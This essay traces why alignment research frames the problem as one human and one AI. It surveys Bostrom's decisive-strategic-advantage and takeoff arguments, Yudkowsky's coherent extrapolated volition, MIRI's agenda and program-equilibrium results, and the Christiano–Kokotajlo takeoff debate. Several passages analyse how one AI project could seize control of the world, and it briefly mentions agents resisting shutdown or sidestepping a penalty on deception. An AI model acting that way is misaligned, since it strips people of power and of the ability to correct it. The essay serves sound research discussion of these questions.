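# How the expectation of a single winning AI shaped the one-human, one-AI statement of the alignment problem

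## What the one-human, one-AI problem statement leaves out

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the simplest statement of the problem, which is probably still the most common, one person wants something and the researcher has to make one machine do it. This statement leaves out a second person who wants something else, and another machine that works for that person.

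One explanation for why so much alignment research starts with one human and one AI is historical. In the 2000s and early 2010s, few people wrote about the dangers of very capable AI, and some of the most influential of them expected a single superintelligence (a system far better than the best humans in practically every field) to take control of the world. If only one AI will ever matter, it makes sense to work on that one. On this explanation, the problem statement is left over from a forecast that many alignment researchers do not share, and people who had expected many competing AIs would have started with a different problem.

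*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), says that safety research has mostly dealt with individual systems and rests on the assumption of a "monolithic" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do any task that humans routinely do. Among its examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers, and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. These methods do take one model at a time. But "rests on" could mean that the methods would suffice only if AGI arrived as a single system, which the paper goes on to argue, or that researchers chose the methods because they expected such a system. The paper gives no historical evidence for the second claim. Human feedback is also an awkward example of it, since developers routinely use the technique on chatbots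 that share the market with many others.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms in this debate became popular through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff of days to months counts as fast, and one of years or more as slow. Bostrom used different cutoffs. According to *Superintelligence 6*, notes from an online reading group on the book, he called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Two writers who both expect a "slow" takeoff may therefore have very different timescales in mind.

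A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom argued that one AI project could gain such a lead, especially in a fast takeoff. If the holder uses it, the result is a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

In a *unipolar* outcome one power shapes the future, and in a *multipolar* outcome several competing powers do. The terms come from international relations, where the powers need not have anything to do with computers. According to the EA Forum's entry on polarity (2021), scholars in that field call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether the world has one, two or more centres of power, though some writers use "multipolar" for anything that is not unipolar.

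A *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts. The term comes from economics and law, where a principal hires an agent to pursue the principal's objectives. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats alignment as a new case of the old problem of getting the agent to do so. Ideally, a contract would specify what the agent should do in every possible circumstance. Nobody can write such a contract for an employee or a machine, so the agent always has gaps to fill, and may fill them in ways the principal would not have wanted.

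Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, named the possible combinations of human principals and AI systems. Each name gives the number of humans first, then the number of AI systems.

- **Single/single.** Someone asks a chatbot to plan a week of dinners.
- **Single/multi.** A manager wants a report on a company's finances. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent takes the request and hands out the parts: another agent searches for news and company filings, another pulls the revenue and income figures out of them, and another runs code to find the trends. The coordinating agent then writes the summary. None of them could have done the whole job alone.
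- **Multi/single.** A family shares one home assistant and disagrees about the heating. Commercial chatbots are in this position all the time. Anthropic lists several "principals" for its model Claude, namely the company itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users, and it gives Claude guidance on how to be helpful across all of them.
- **Multi/multi.** The buyer and the seller of a used car each leave the haggling to an AI assistant. A less homely case, which Critch and Krueger use, is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the automated trading systems of competing firms interacted and US share prices plunged.

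It can be unclear how many humans or AI systems a case involves. For Critch and Krueger, a whole institution can count as a "single human" if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to model it as one person, though they consider when this condition holds to be an open research question. Similarly, the manager who ordered the financial report may see four AI systems or one composite system, and both views are useful for some purposes. A large company directing a fleet of agents could therefore count as a single/single case, so single/single research may not be limited to one user with one chatbot.

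### How many AIs, how many principals, how many powers

A forecast of "one AI" can refer to the number of AI systems that exist, the number of principals they serve, or the number of powers at the top of the world order. People often switch between these meanings without noticing. The word "singleton" makes this easy because it sounds like the name of a solitary machine.

Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, a short note based on remarks published in 2002, defines a singleton by its political powers and doesn't require it to be an AI. A singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if nothing else were strong enough to thwart it. So could a world dictatorship, a democratic world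 republic, or a moral code that included a rule to favour its followers and was enforced well enough that joining became in everyone's interest. All of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. An ordinary world government might not even qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth, because it would have rivals.

Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide how it acts. Even a machine singleton might stay almost invisible, enforcing only a few background conditions.

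The numbers can therefore vary separately. Several of the worlds below adapt examples from the note.

| World | AI systems | Principals | Powers at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator rules through one superintelligence | one | one | one |
| A dictator rules through a fleet of different AIs | many | one | one |
| One superintelligence keeps the peace on behalf of all humanity | one | everyone | one |
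| Citizens of a democratic world republic each have their own AIs | many | many | one |
| Rival states jointly run one AI that monitors a treaty between them | one | several | several |
| Rival states each run their own AI | several | several | several |

Four of these worlds are unipolar, but only the one in which a dictator has a single machine consists of one human and one AI. So someone can expect a unipolar future without expecting a single AI or a single principal.

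Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and this forecast did not originally depend on AI. Part of his case was the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. A decisive lead in AI was one of several possible routes, along with molecular nanotechnology, better surveillance, and growing public support after a catastrophe.

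Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on *Superintelligence*, points out in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that the copies of one AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity, yet the program could still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies. Grace thinks new technologies usually turn out this way. A company might sell versions of its AI to all sorts of organisations, each modified for the buyer's goals. In a sense that AI would have taken over the world, but its copies would be working for much of society.

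Later writers have not always distinguished the number of AIs from the number of humans or governments in control. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several do. By that definition, a world government that relied on a thousand different superintelligences could count as multipolar, though a scholar of international relations would call it unipolar. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* uses "unipolar" both for governments nationalising the AI companies or working closely with them and for a lone AI breaking out of human control.

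A thought experiment by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also shows that a problem can involve many AIs but only one principal. They ask the reader to suppose that each new AGI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AGI wins, there is a ten per cent chance that it is friendly. If there are many AGIs, about a tenth will be friendly, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is probably safer, as long as the AGIs do not fight persistent wars in which humans get hurt. Both cases treat "humanity" as a single principal whose values each AGI either shares or does not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not consider what happens when AGIs are loyal to different humans who disagree.

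The number of actors that hold power does not determine how dangerous the future is, either. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) defines the danger as practically all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI system or to many that compete with each other, and notes that discussions sometimes treat a single misaligned agent dominating the world as the central threat. Chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the world. A researcher could therefore be very worried about misaligned AI, and work on aligning a single system, without ever having expected a single winner.

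The forecast of a single winning AI can explain the one AI in the problem statement much more easily than the one human. If one AI will control the future, a researcher can reasonably ignore interactions between AIs, because the winner will have no other AI to interact with. But the question of whom it serves becomes as serious as it could be, because the people it leaves out will have no other AI to turn to. Taken at face value, the forecast therefore points towards multi/single research, in which one AI has all of humanity as its principals.

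Alignment research has treated the number of humans and the number of AIs separately. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes early alignment work as aimed at one human's instructions, intent or revealed preferences, and later work as increasingly aimed at a diverse population. The number of humans could grow while the number of AIs stayed at one. This chronology is too simple, since a 2004 proposal already had a single superintelligence serving everybody.

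### What would show that the forecast mattered

The most direct evidence would be researchers saying that they study one AI because they expect one AI to win. Such statements deserve a good deal of weight if the researchers made them at the time of the work, and less if critics later attribute this reasoning to them, as *Distributional AGI Safety* does.

People who rejected the forecast of a single winning AI but kept the one-human, one-AI framing would be evidence against the forecast's influence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is at least one good candidate. In a dissent contributed to Grace's notes in 2014, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread and that larger groups overtake small ones with a technical lead. Christiano thought it conceivable but unlikely that a team with a billion-dollar budget would get the roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity it would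 need to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano later defined *intent alignment* as an AI trying to do what its operator wants it to do, a definition with one AI and one operator. This one case is weak evidence, because people can inherit a framing from colleagues whose forecast they reject. Still, an expectation of a single winner can hardly have been Christiano's own reason for adopting the framing.

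The one-human, one-AI framing could also have come from other sources, such as robotics. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined what researchers now call an assistance game, a two-player game between "a human or principal" and "a robot or agent". Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) traces this line of research to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in which a learner watches a demonstrator and infers what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. That setting already has one demonstrator and one learner, and it doesn't assume that a single AI will win.

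Something besides the influence of economics must explain why alignment researchers so often took the simplest case, with one human and one AI. The textbook principal and agent resemble that pair, but *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* mentions that economics also includes extensive work on institutions with many principals and agents. Researchers who borrowed from economics could have borrowed that work too.

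Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, agree that most alignment research concerns one superintelligent system, but they find the same focus throughout machine learning. Scaling laws predict how one model improves with more parameters, data and computing power. Benchmarks score one model at a time, and companies sell the model that tops the leaderboard. This focus probably helps explain why the one-human, one-AI framing has lasted. It explains less about the framing's origin, because the scaling laws and leaderboards they cite date from 2020 or later, and assistance games already had one human and one robot in 2016.

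Critch and Krueger criticize the narrow focus on single/single problems, which involve one human and one AI, but they also offer the plainest explanation for it. In their account, these problems are perhaps conceptually simpler, and getting an AI system to do what even one human wants is still hard in many domains. A researcher who reasons this way is starting with the easier case, as researchers in most fields do, and may hold any forecast about whether a single AI will win.

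None of these sources excludes the others. A roboticist could have taken the two-player setting from earlier robotics and then seen no point in extending it because they expected a single AI to win. There would be little written evidence of this influence, since researchers seldom explain why they did not study something. A better test is whether people who expected many AIs from the start asked for different research.

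## Friendly AI: one superintelligence serving all of humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky described what the first superintelligence should do, assuming its programmers could control its goals. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he called the machine he hoped to build a "Friendly AI". His proposal is probably the clearest early case of a research programme built around a single AI, but that AI would have billions of principals, because it was meant to serve all of humanity.

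The plan works only if the Friendly AI comes first. Yudkowsky imagines that his group finds the money and the people, solves the technical problems and starts a superintelligence, "all before anyone else throws something together" that can improve itself but has no safe goal. He thinks somebody might well build such an AI without understanding it, because blind trial and error mostly needs computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. In one example, people train an AI to make humans smile, and it covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

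Other AI projects matter in this plan only because they might finish sooner. Yudkowsky worried less about terrorists than about well-funded university researchers, who would cause the same disaster and were more likely to do so first. He never discusses a second superintelligence existing alongside the Friendly one, nor does he argue that there couldn't be one. He answers the question of where his machine gets so much power with a joke about gods and links to two other documents. He did defend the underlying expectation, that an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, in a 2008 online debate with Hanson.

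### From what people ask for to what they would want

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. In a sense Fred wanted box B all along, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. A superintelligence that served people's volitions would have to work out what they would want under better conditions, which it would do in roughly four steps under Yudkowsky's proposal.

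1. The AI models each person's mind in enough detail to predict how that person's opinions would change.
2. It works out what each of them would want with more knowledge, more time and ability to think, and a character closer to the one they wish they had. It also models how people would influence each other as they matured.
3. It looks for wishes on which these extrapolated people strongly agree, and acts on those.
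4. It asks what they would like to put in its place.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, agreement depends on how firmly people hold a preference as well as how many hold it, so a vague preference held by 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a firm one held by 10 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to block something than to bring it about. For example, suppose people's distant future selves would very probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

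Yudkowsky changed his mind about the status of these rules within two days of writing them, because a requirement to compromise might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt, and replacing it was the main purpose. This is why he calls the procedure an *initial dynamic*. Its output could be a different superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. In a mailing-list post, he added that the collective volition would itself make the decisions about the AI's code, rather than being something external that a separate AI tries to satisfy.

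If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would stop, visibly and harmlessly. Until the last moment, the programmers could also refuse to go ahead. They might appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but nobody could adjust it to suit their own preferences.

### Why not serve each person separately?

One alternative is an AI that gives each individual what that individual would want. Yudkowsky doesn't object to ending up with such an AI, but he objects to starting with one, because the programmers would first have to write rules for how individuals' wishes interact, and they might get the rules wrong. If the AI answered to each person separately, nobody would have the authority to change the rules, and the mistake would last forever. If it answered to humanity collectively, humanity could always vote to switch to an individual system.

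The programmers would even have to decide who counts as an individual. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the AI extrapolated a six-month-old baby's volition separately from everyone else's. Nothing in the baby's mind specifies that it should grow into an adult human; that comes from its parents and its genes. An AI that took the baby's wishes literally might turn it into something else, which would horrify almost everyone else.

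The one-way argument is a good reason to have some way to amend the rules, but a weaker reason to let a majority amend them. Someone who prefers the individual system could add a clause allowing changes if everyone, or 95 per cent of people, consented. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that any such clause is already a collective procedure, and that requiring unanimity would leave humanity stuck with the programmers' mistakes. The dispute would then be over how large a majority should be able to overrule a minority, which the one-way argument does not settle.

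The collective system can also lead to outcomes that can't be reversed. Yudkowsky accepts that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. When a questioner with libertarian views says this feels wrong, he answers that programmers who wrote a bill of rights into the machine would be taking over the world. He relies on the Last Judge instead. Starting with the collective system therefore keeps more options open only as long as the majority doesn't close them. The individual system, though rigid, would at least have protected the 20 per cent.

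The argument also depends on there being one AI. A mistake in the rules lasts forever because everyone lives under the same AI and nobody can leave or compete with it. Even the alternative that Yudkowsky rejects is a single AI granting billions of separate wishes. He doesn't consider billions of people who each have their own AI and would have to settle their conflicts by bargaining or law.

### Six billion principals

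In ARCHES terms, this is a multi/single programme, with six billion humans and one AI. Yudkowsky's moral reason for including everybody is that the programmers are ordinary people who deserve no more say than anyone else. His practical reason is that if they favoured themselves, others would have a motive to fight over the machine.

He supports this with a thought experiment about what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were competent enough to build a superintelligence and honestly afraid of getting it wrong. He can't tell them to adopt his values, because they would not listen, just as he would ignore their advice to follow the Qur'an. The best that either side can offer the other is a procedure that favors no particular group. It would include the whole world and extrapolate far enough for everyone to outgrow their errors, which each side expects would vindicate its own view.

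These reasons get much of their strength from the expectation that only one machine will matter. If rival groups could each build their own superintelligence, they would have much less need for a neutral formula. At least in this case, the forecast of a single winner led to more principals, and the single human in the usual problem statement did not come from Friendly AI.

The programme may still have contributed to the neglect of conflicts between principals. Yudkowsky's AI would infer people's wishes from models of their minds, perhaps from complete readouts of their brains, so it would not have to bargain with anyone or allow for people lying about what they wanted. After the extrapolation it would have one set of goals, much as it would if it served one person. An online entry on the idea, also titled *coherent extrapolated volition*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, for a single human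 too, the AI should act only on the parts of that person's volition that cohere.

He also discouraged people from discussing what humanity would want. He thought such arguments were fun but useless as long as nobody knew how to give an AI any goal. Members of his mailing list who wanted to speculate about the outcome had to donate to the Singularity Institute first. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity. Pointing out problems and discussing the technical side remained free.

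### What the premise made urgent

In 2004, the first technical problem in Friendly AI was keeping a goal intact in a system that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky called this relatively straightforward in theory at the time, but ten years later his colleagues presented it as an open problem with a serious obstacle.

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research agenda. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They ask how to make an agent pursue the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to keep the agent cooperative while its programmers correct their mistakes. They expect that humans will probably build a system that creates or becomes a superintelligence, rather than build the superintelligence directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the original system reasons about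 its successor.

This is hard because the original cannot predict every move of a smarter successor, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds. It cannot safely base that trust on the argument that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way. Under Löb's theorem, a sufficiently strong logical system that proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true" also proves the statement itself. An agent that accepted this principle for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. Soares and Fallenstein call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle and report only partial solutions.

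Their work on error tolerance also concerns one agent and the people who run it. The "shutdown problem" is to design an agent that switches itself off when someone presses a button but has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. The obvious fixes tend to fail. For instance, if the programmers penalise deception, the agent has a reason to find behaviour that serves the same purpose but falls outside their definition of deception.

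Soares and Fallenstein never argue that there will be only one AI. They chose problems that humans cannot safely leave to early smart machines, that researchers could already work on, that few others were studying, and that would help with alignment in particular. They do assume that AI may improve itself rapidly, which makes mistakes in the first system very serious. But the problems would remain with a thousand self-improving AIs, since each would need stable goals and a working off switch. The forecast of a single winner isn't needed to explain why MIRI thought these problems were important, but it does make the agenda look more complete, because the agenda leaves out AIs with different owners and conflicting instructions.

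By 2014 the principal had also changed. Soares and Fallenstein write mostly about an AI that learns the preferences of its "operators". They add in a footnote that it could instead learn the preferences of all humans, or all sapient creatures, and that the technical problem needs solving either way. They warn that total control of a superintelligence would give a few people unprecedented power, but they largely set the question aside. MIRI retitled the agenda paper "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, according to an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes the second agenda as research on how to keep learning systems "aligned with the interests of the operators". So MIRI arrived at something close to one human and one AI by treating the choice of principal as a separate question, which didn't require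 anyone there to believe that a single person should control the winning AI.

### Programs that read each other's source code

MIRI also produced a well-known result about two AIs with different goals, which counts against the view that the forecast of a single winning AI dictated its research. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues developed the result at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and presented it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Yudkowsky was one of the six authors.

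In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the version that Barasz and colleagues study, the players are computer programs that meet once and can read each other's source code before choosing. Earlier researchers had found a program that can cooperate in this setting and that no opponent can exploit, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

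Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program. But their cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect.

FairBot avoids the problem by searching for a proof, in a standard axiom system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects if there isn't. If the axioms are sound, no opponent can exploit it. What FairBot does against another FairBot is less obvious, since each one's choice depends on a proof about the other, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent.

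Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let P be the statement that they do. If P had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. This can be proved in the axiom system from the programs' code, so the system proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev had discovered this argument earlier, in an unpublished draft. The argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, because it depends only on what the programs do.

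Barasz and colleagues were not fully satisfied with FairBot, because it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could gain by defecting. Their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. That proof needs slightly stronger axioms, which include the assumption that the original axioms are consistent.

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against a rewritten copy of itself | Against FairBot |
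|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting an unconditional cooperator by comparing the cooperator to a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but doesn't. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. A person who cared about the virus's welfare would have different payoffs and would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. This reply works as decision theory, but it leaves any concern for others to the payoffs. The result therefore doesn't show whether an AI will care about people, and its programs have no principals whose interests they serve.

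The group expected one superintelligence but studied two programs because it was interested in how a single agent should make decisions, and the second program was there mainly to test the first. Barasz and colleagues say that alternatives to standard decision theory inspired the work, and Soares and Fallenstein discuss it under that heading. An agent that considers only the physical effects of its choice will defect even against an exact copy of itself, although the copy is bound to do the same. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a flaw in the agent's reasoning that would matter whenever others, including humans, can predict what the agent will do. The six co-authors may also have differed in their forecasts, since one of them, Paul Christiano, doubted that one project would outcompete the world.

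Whatever the motive, the result was useful to people who study how multiple AIs interact. The bibliography of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists a version from a 2014 workshop on multi-agent interaction, and a related result for agents with limited resources that Andrew Critch, later a co-author of ARCHES, published in 2019. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation again in an appendix.

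Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether the result implies that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Real agents can't count on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find.

### Several superintelligences, according to Yudkowsky and Soares

By 2025 Yudkowsky no longer treated a single AI as a premise. That year he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that they are not predicting a single dominant AI and that the question "seems like a hard call". One AI might use its head start to take control of the world. Several AIs might build a joint successor to represent their combined goals, or find a way to fuse their minds and avoid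 the losses from competing.

They conclude that a plan that depends on AIs having trouble coordinating is off to a bad start. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* is similarly doubtful about pitting AIs against one another when nobody knows how to make any of them want good things for people. On this view, knowing how many superintelligences there will be doesn't help much, because several could end up acting as one.

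The 2014 theorems by Barasz and colleagues give this some support. Programs that can inspect each other's source code can cooperate without having built up trust, while humans have no source code to show them. But in games with more than one acceptable way to cooperate, programs like FairBot still have to bargain over which one to choose, and the researchers had no solution for this. They found it even harder to imagine three programs agreeing on how to divide a fixed prize. AIs that merged would face the same kind of bargaining problem, because they would have to decide how much weight to give each one's goals.

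## Bostrom's argument that one project could gain a decisive lead

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal offered little explanation of why the first superintelligence would have no equals. Nick Bostrom took up the question in *Superintelligence* (2014). His answer depends mainly on how much time separates the leading AI project from the next one and how long the takeoff from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence lasts. If the leader completes its takeoff before its nearest rival reaches human level, it will for a while have the only superintelligence.

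To estimate how far the leading project might be ahead of the next, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The Soviet atomic bomb came 49 months after the American one, but the second country to launch a satellite was only about four months behind the first, and the second to put a person in space about one month behind. Gaps like these are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom therefore thought it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and highly likely that several would go through a slow one together. Either outcome was possible in a takeoff of moderate length. However, six Cold War races are a small sample, and weak evidence about companies that hire each other's staff and read each other's papers.

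### How long the takeoff might last

In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the *optimisation power* applied to it (the skilled effort that goes into improving it) divided by its *recalcitrance* (how hard it is to improve). The effort can come from the project's own staff, the rest of the world, or the system itself. At first people do nearly all the work. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined, and from then on every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one.

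After the crossover, growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant and faster still if it falls. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a system doubles in capability every 18 months while humans do the work. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months the system is a thousand times as capable. He does not offer this as a forecast, and real systems would run into physical limits.

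Bostrom had some reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A project could buy more computers for a program that already worked, and a system that had learned to read as well as a person could quickly absorb the internet. But he allowed that the first human-level AI might need supercomputers that would be expensive to multiply, in which case the takeoff could be slow.

Because a takeoff accelerates, two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and one can still end up far ahead of the other. Bostrom supposes that a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and that one project starts six months before the next. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15, so the leader has three months to disable it.

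Katja Grace pointed out a difficulty with the first phase in the comments on her 2014 reading-group notes. If most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast as the leader. The leader would then have to widen its lead during the second phase, once its own system was doing most of the work.

### What a six-month lead is worth

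The length of the takeoff matters because it affects how large a capability lead a given head start produces. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with capability doubling every *d* months, and one is *g* months behind. The leader is then 2^(*g*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month gap, the ratio is 2^(1/2), or about 1.4, if capability doubles every year, and 2^6, or 64, if it doubles every month.

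The example keeps the doubling time constant, but Bostrom expects it to shorten, which would make the ratio larger. It also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and copying would make the ratio smaller. No unit of capability gives "64 times" a clear meaning, and a system that is 64 times as good at writing software may not be 64 times as good at winning a war. Most importantly, the calculation compares the leader with only one follower, while a project that wanted to dominate the world would have to overcome everyone else together, including countries with nuclear weapons.

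### Keeping the lead and using it

Followers can often copy a leader's ideas, and governments can tax, nationalise or break up a company that gets too far ahead. Bostrom compares imitation to cycling, in which the riders behind save energy because the leader shields them from the wind. A rider who falls too far back loses that shelter, and a project that does the same may be unable to use new discoveries that build on technology it lacks. The leader may also stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. Bostrom thought an AI would be better at secrecy than a company, because its parts need not have interests of their own and it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire.

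A decisive lead produces a singleton only if somebody uses it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and a few prominent people, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a first strike. In 1946 the US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly to an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and the two countries began an arms race.

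Bostrom lists several things that restrain human leaders. States rarely risk all their territory for a small chance of getting ten times as much. A war of conquest kills huge numbers of people and is enormously expensive. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then exclude the remaining twenty-five. An AI that was a single unified agent would have no fellow conspirators to fear, and its goals might make it more willing to gamble. The loss of life and money would also be smaller for any leader, human or machine, so far ahead that it could disarm every other country without hurting anyone.

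The part of Bostrom's argument about internal conflict depends heavily on the AI being one agent. In 2026 developers often run large teams of AI agents, and the argument applies to such a team only if its members share a goal.

Bostrom's argument establishes much less about the number of principals. He distinguishes the people who build a system from those who control whether and how it is built. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and they answered to the US military, which answered to the government and ultimately to American voters, then about a tenth of the world's adults. The calculation of the winning AI project's lead would be the same whether one person or a large part of humanity directed it.

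### Several superintelligences in the same book

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one, but he did not rule it out. His book, the most influential one to argue for a single winner, also has a chapter on worlds with several competing superintelligences, which begins by explaining why such worlds call for different research. If there is a singleton, the outcome depends almost entirely on its values, so predicting the outcome requires studying whether its makers can control it and what they want. If there are several powers, the outcome also depends on how they interact, so game theory, economics and evolutionary theory become useful.

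The chapter's main example is an economy with secure property rights and little regulation, a model that Bostrom associates with the economist Robin Hanson. Machines can do nearly every job more cheaply than people, so wages fall below what a person needs to live. Owners of capital receive almost all income, compared with about 30 per cent historically. Humanity as a whole could become very rich because the economy is growing enormously, but many people own nothing. Digital workers can also copy themselves in minutes, so their numbers could grow until each earned barely enough to keep running. Bostrom compares human workers to American horses, whose population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s.

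Aligned AIs would solve only some of this. A loyal AI could invest a person's savings as skilfully as any machine invests its own, so humans would not steadily lose their share of the world's wealth to machines with better judgment. But loyal AIs would still take people's jobs, and those without savings would need help from a government or from somebody rich.

Bostrom also doubted that a world with many powers would stay that way. Two projects might become superintelligent a few days apart, with neither able to dominate the other. If their AIs then did research thousands of times faster than people, a lead of a few days could be decisive in the race for the next major technology. Groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal could grow larger than any human organisation. The powers could also unite by treaty. A multipolar world might therefore become a singleton some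 time after the takeoff, and an AI would not have to be the cause.

### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that weaker AI systems would transform the world before anyone built a very powerful one. He expected that before anyone built an AI that could do all of AI research, others would have built AIs that did it slightly worse but were already useful enough to attract money and speed up progress. The inventor of the better system would then be competing with people who had nearly the same thing. In Bostrom's fast scenario, by contrast, the world may look fairly normal until one project takes off.

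Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) uses this definition to state his side of the debate. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, while at a more ordinary 3 per cent it takes about 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, but gave a fast one a chance of about one in three.

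Christiano and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether AI systems could stay much less useful until they cross some threshold and then improve very quickly. In the 2014 discussion, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as different from other technologies.

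### Kokotajlo's reply and his correction

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tried to show that Christiano's premise was compatible with a single winner. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. During and after the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world, since military technology was changing so quickly that the best fleet of 1850 was obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Technology companies sometimes have leads that long, and a company that kept its discoveries secret while using everyone else's might extend its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would be able to take over at 30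 per cent or more.

Christiano replied that a company could not stay competitive by hoarding. It would have to sell something to pay for chips, energy and other companies' private inventions. In 2019 investors could support an AI laboratory that lost money for years, but in an economy growing very fast, a company that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with its rivals. Others suggested that the company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it worked, and Kokotajlo thought a government could tax the boom to pay for a secret project.

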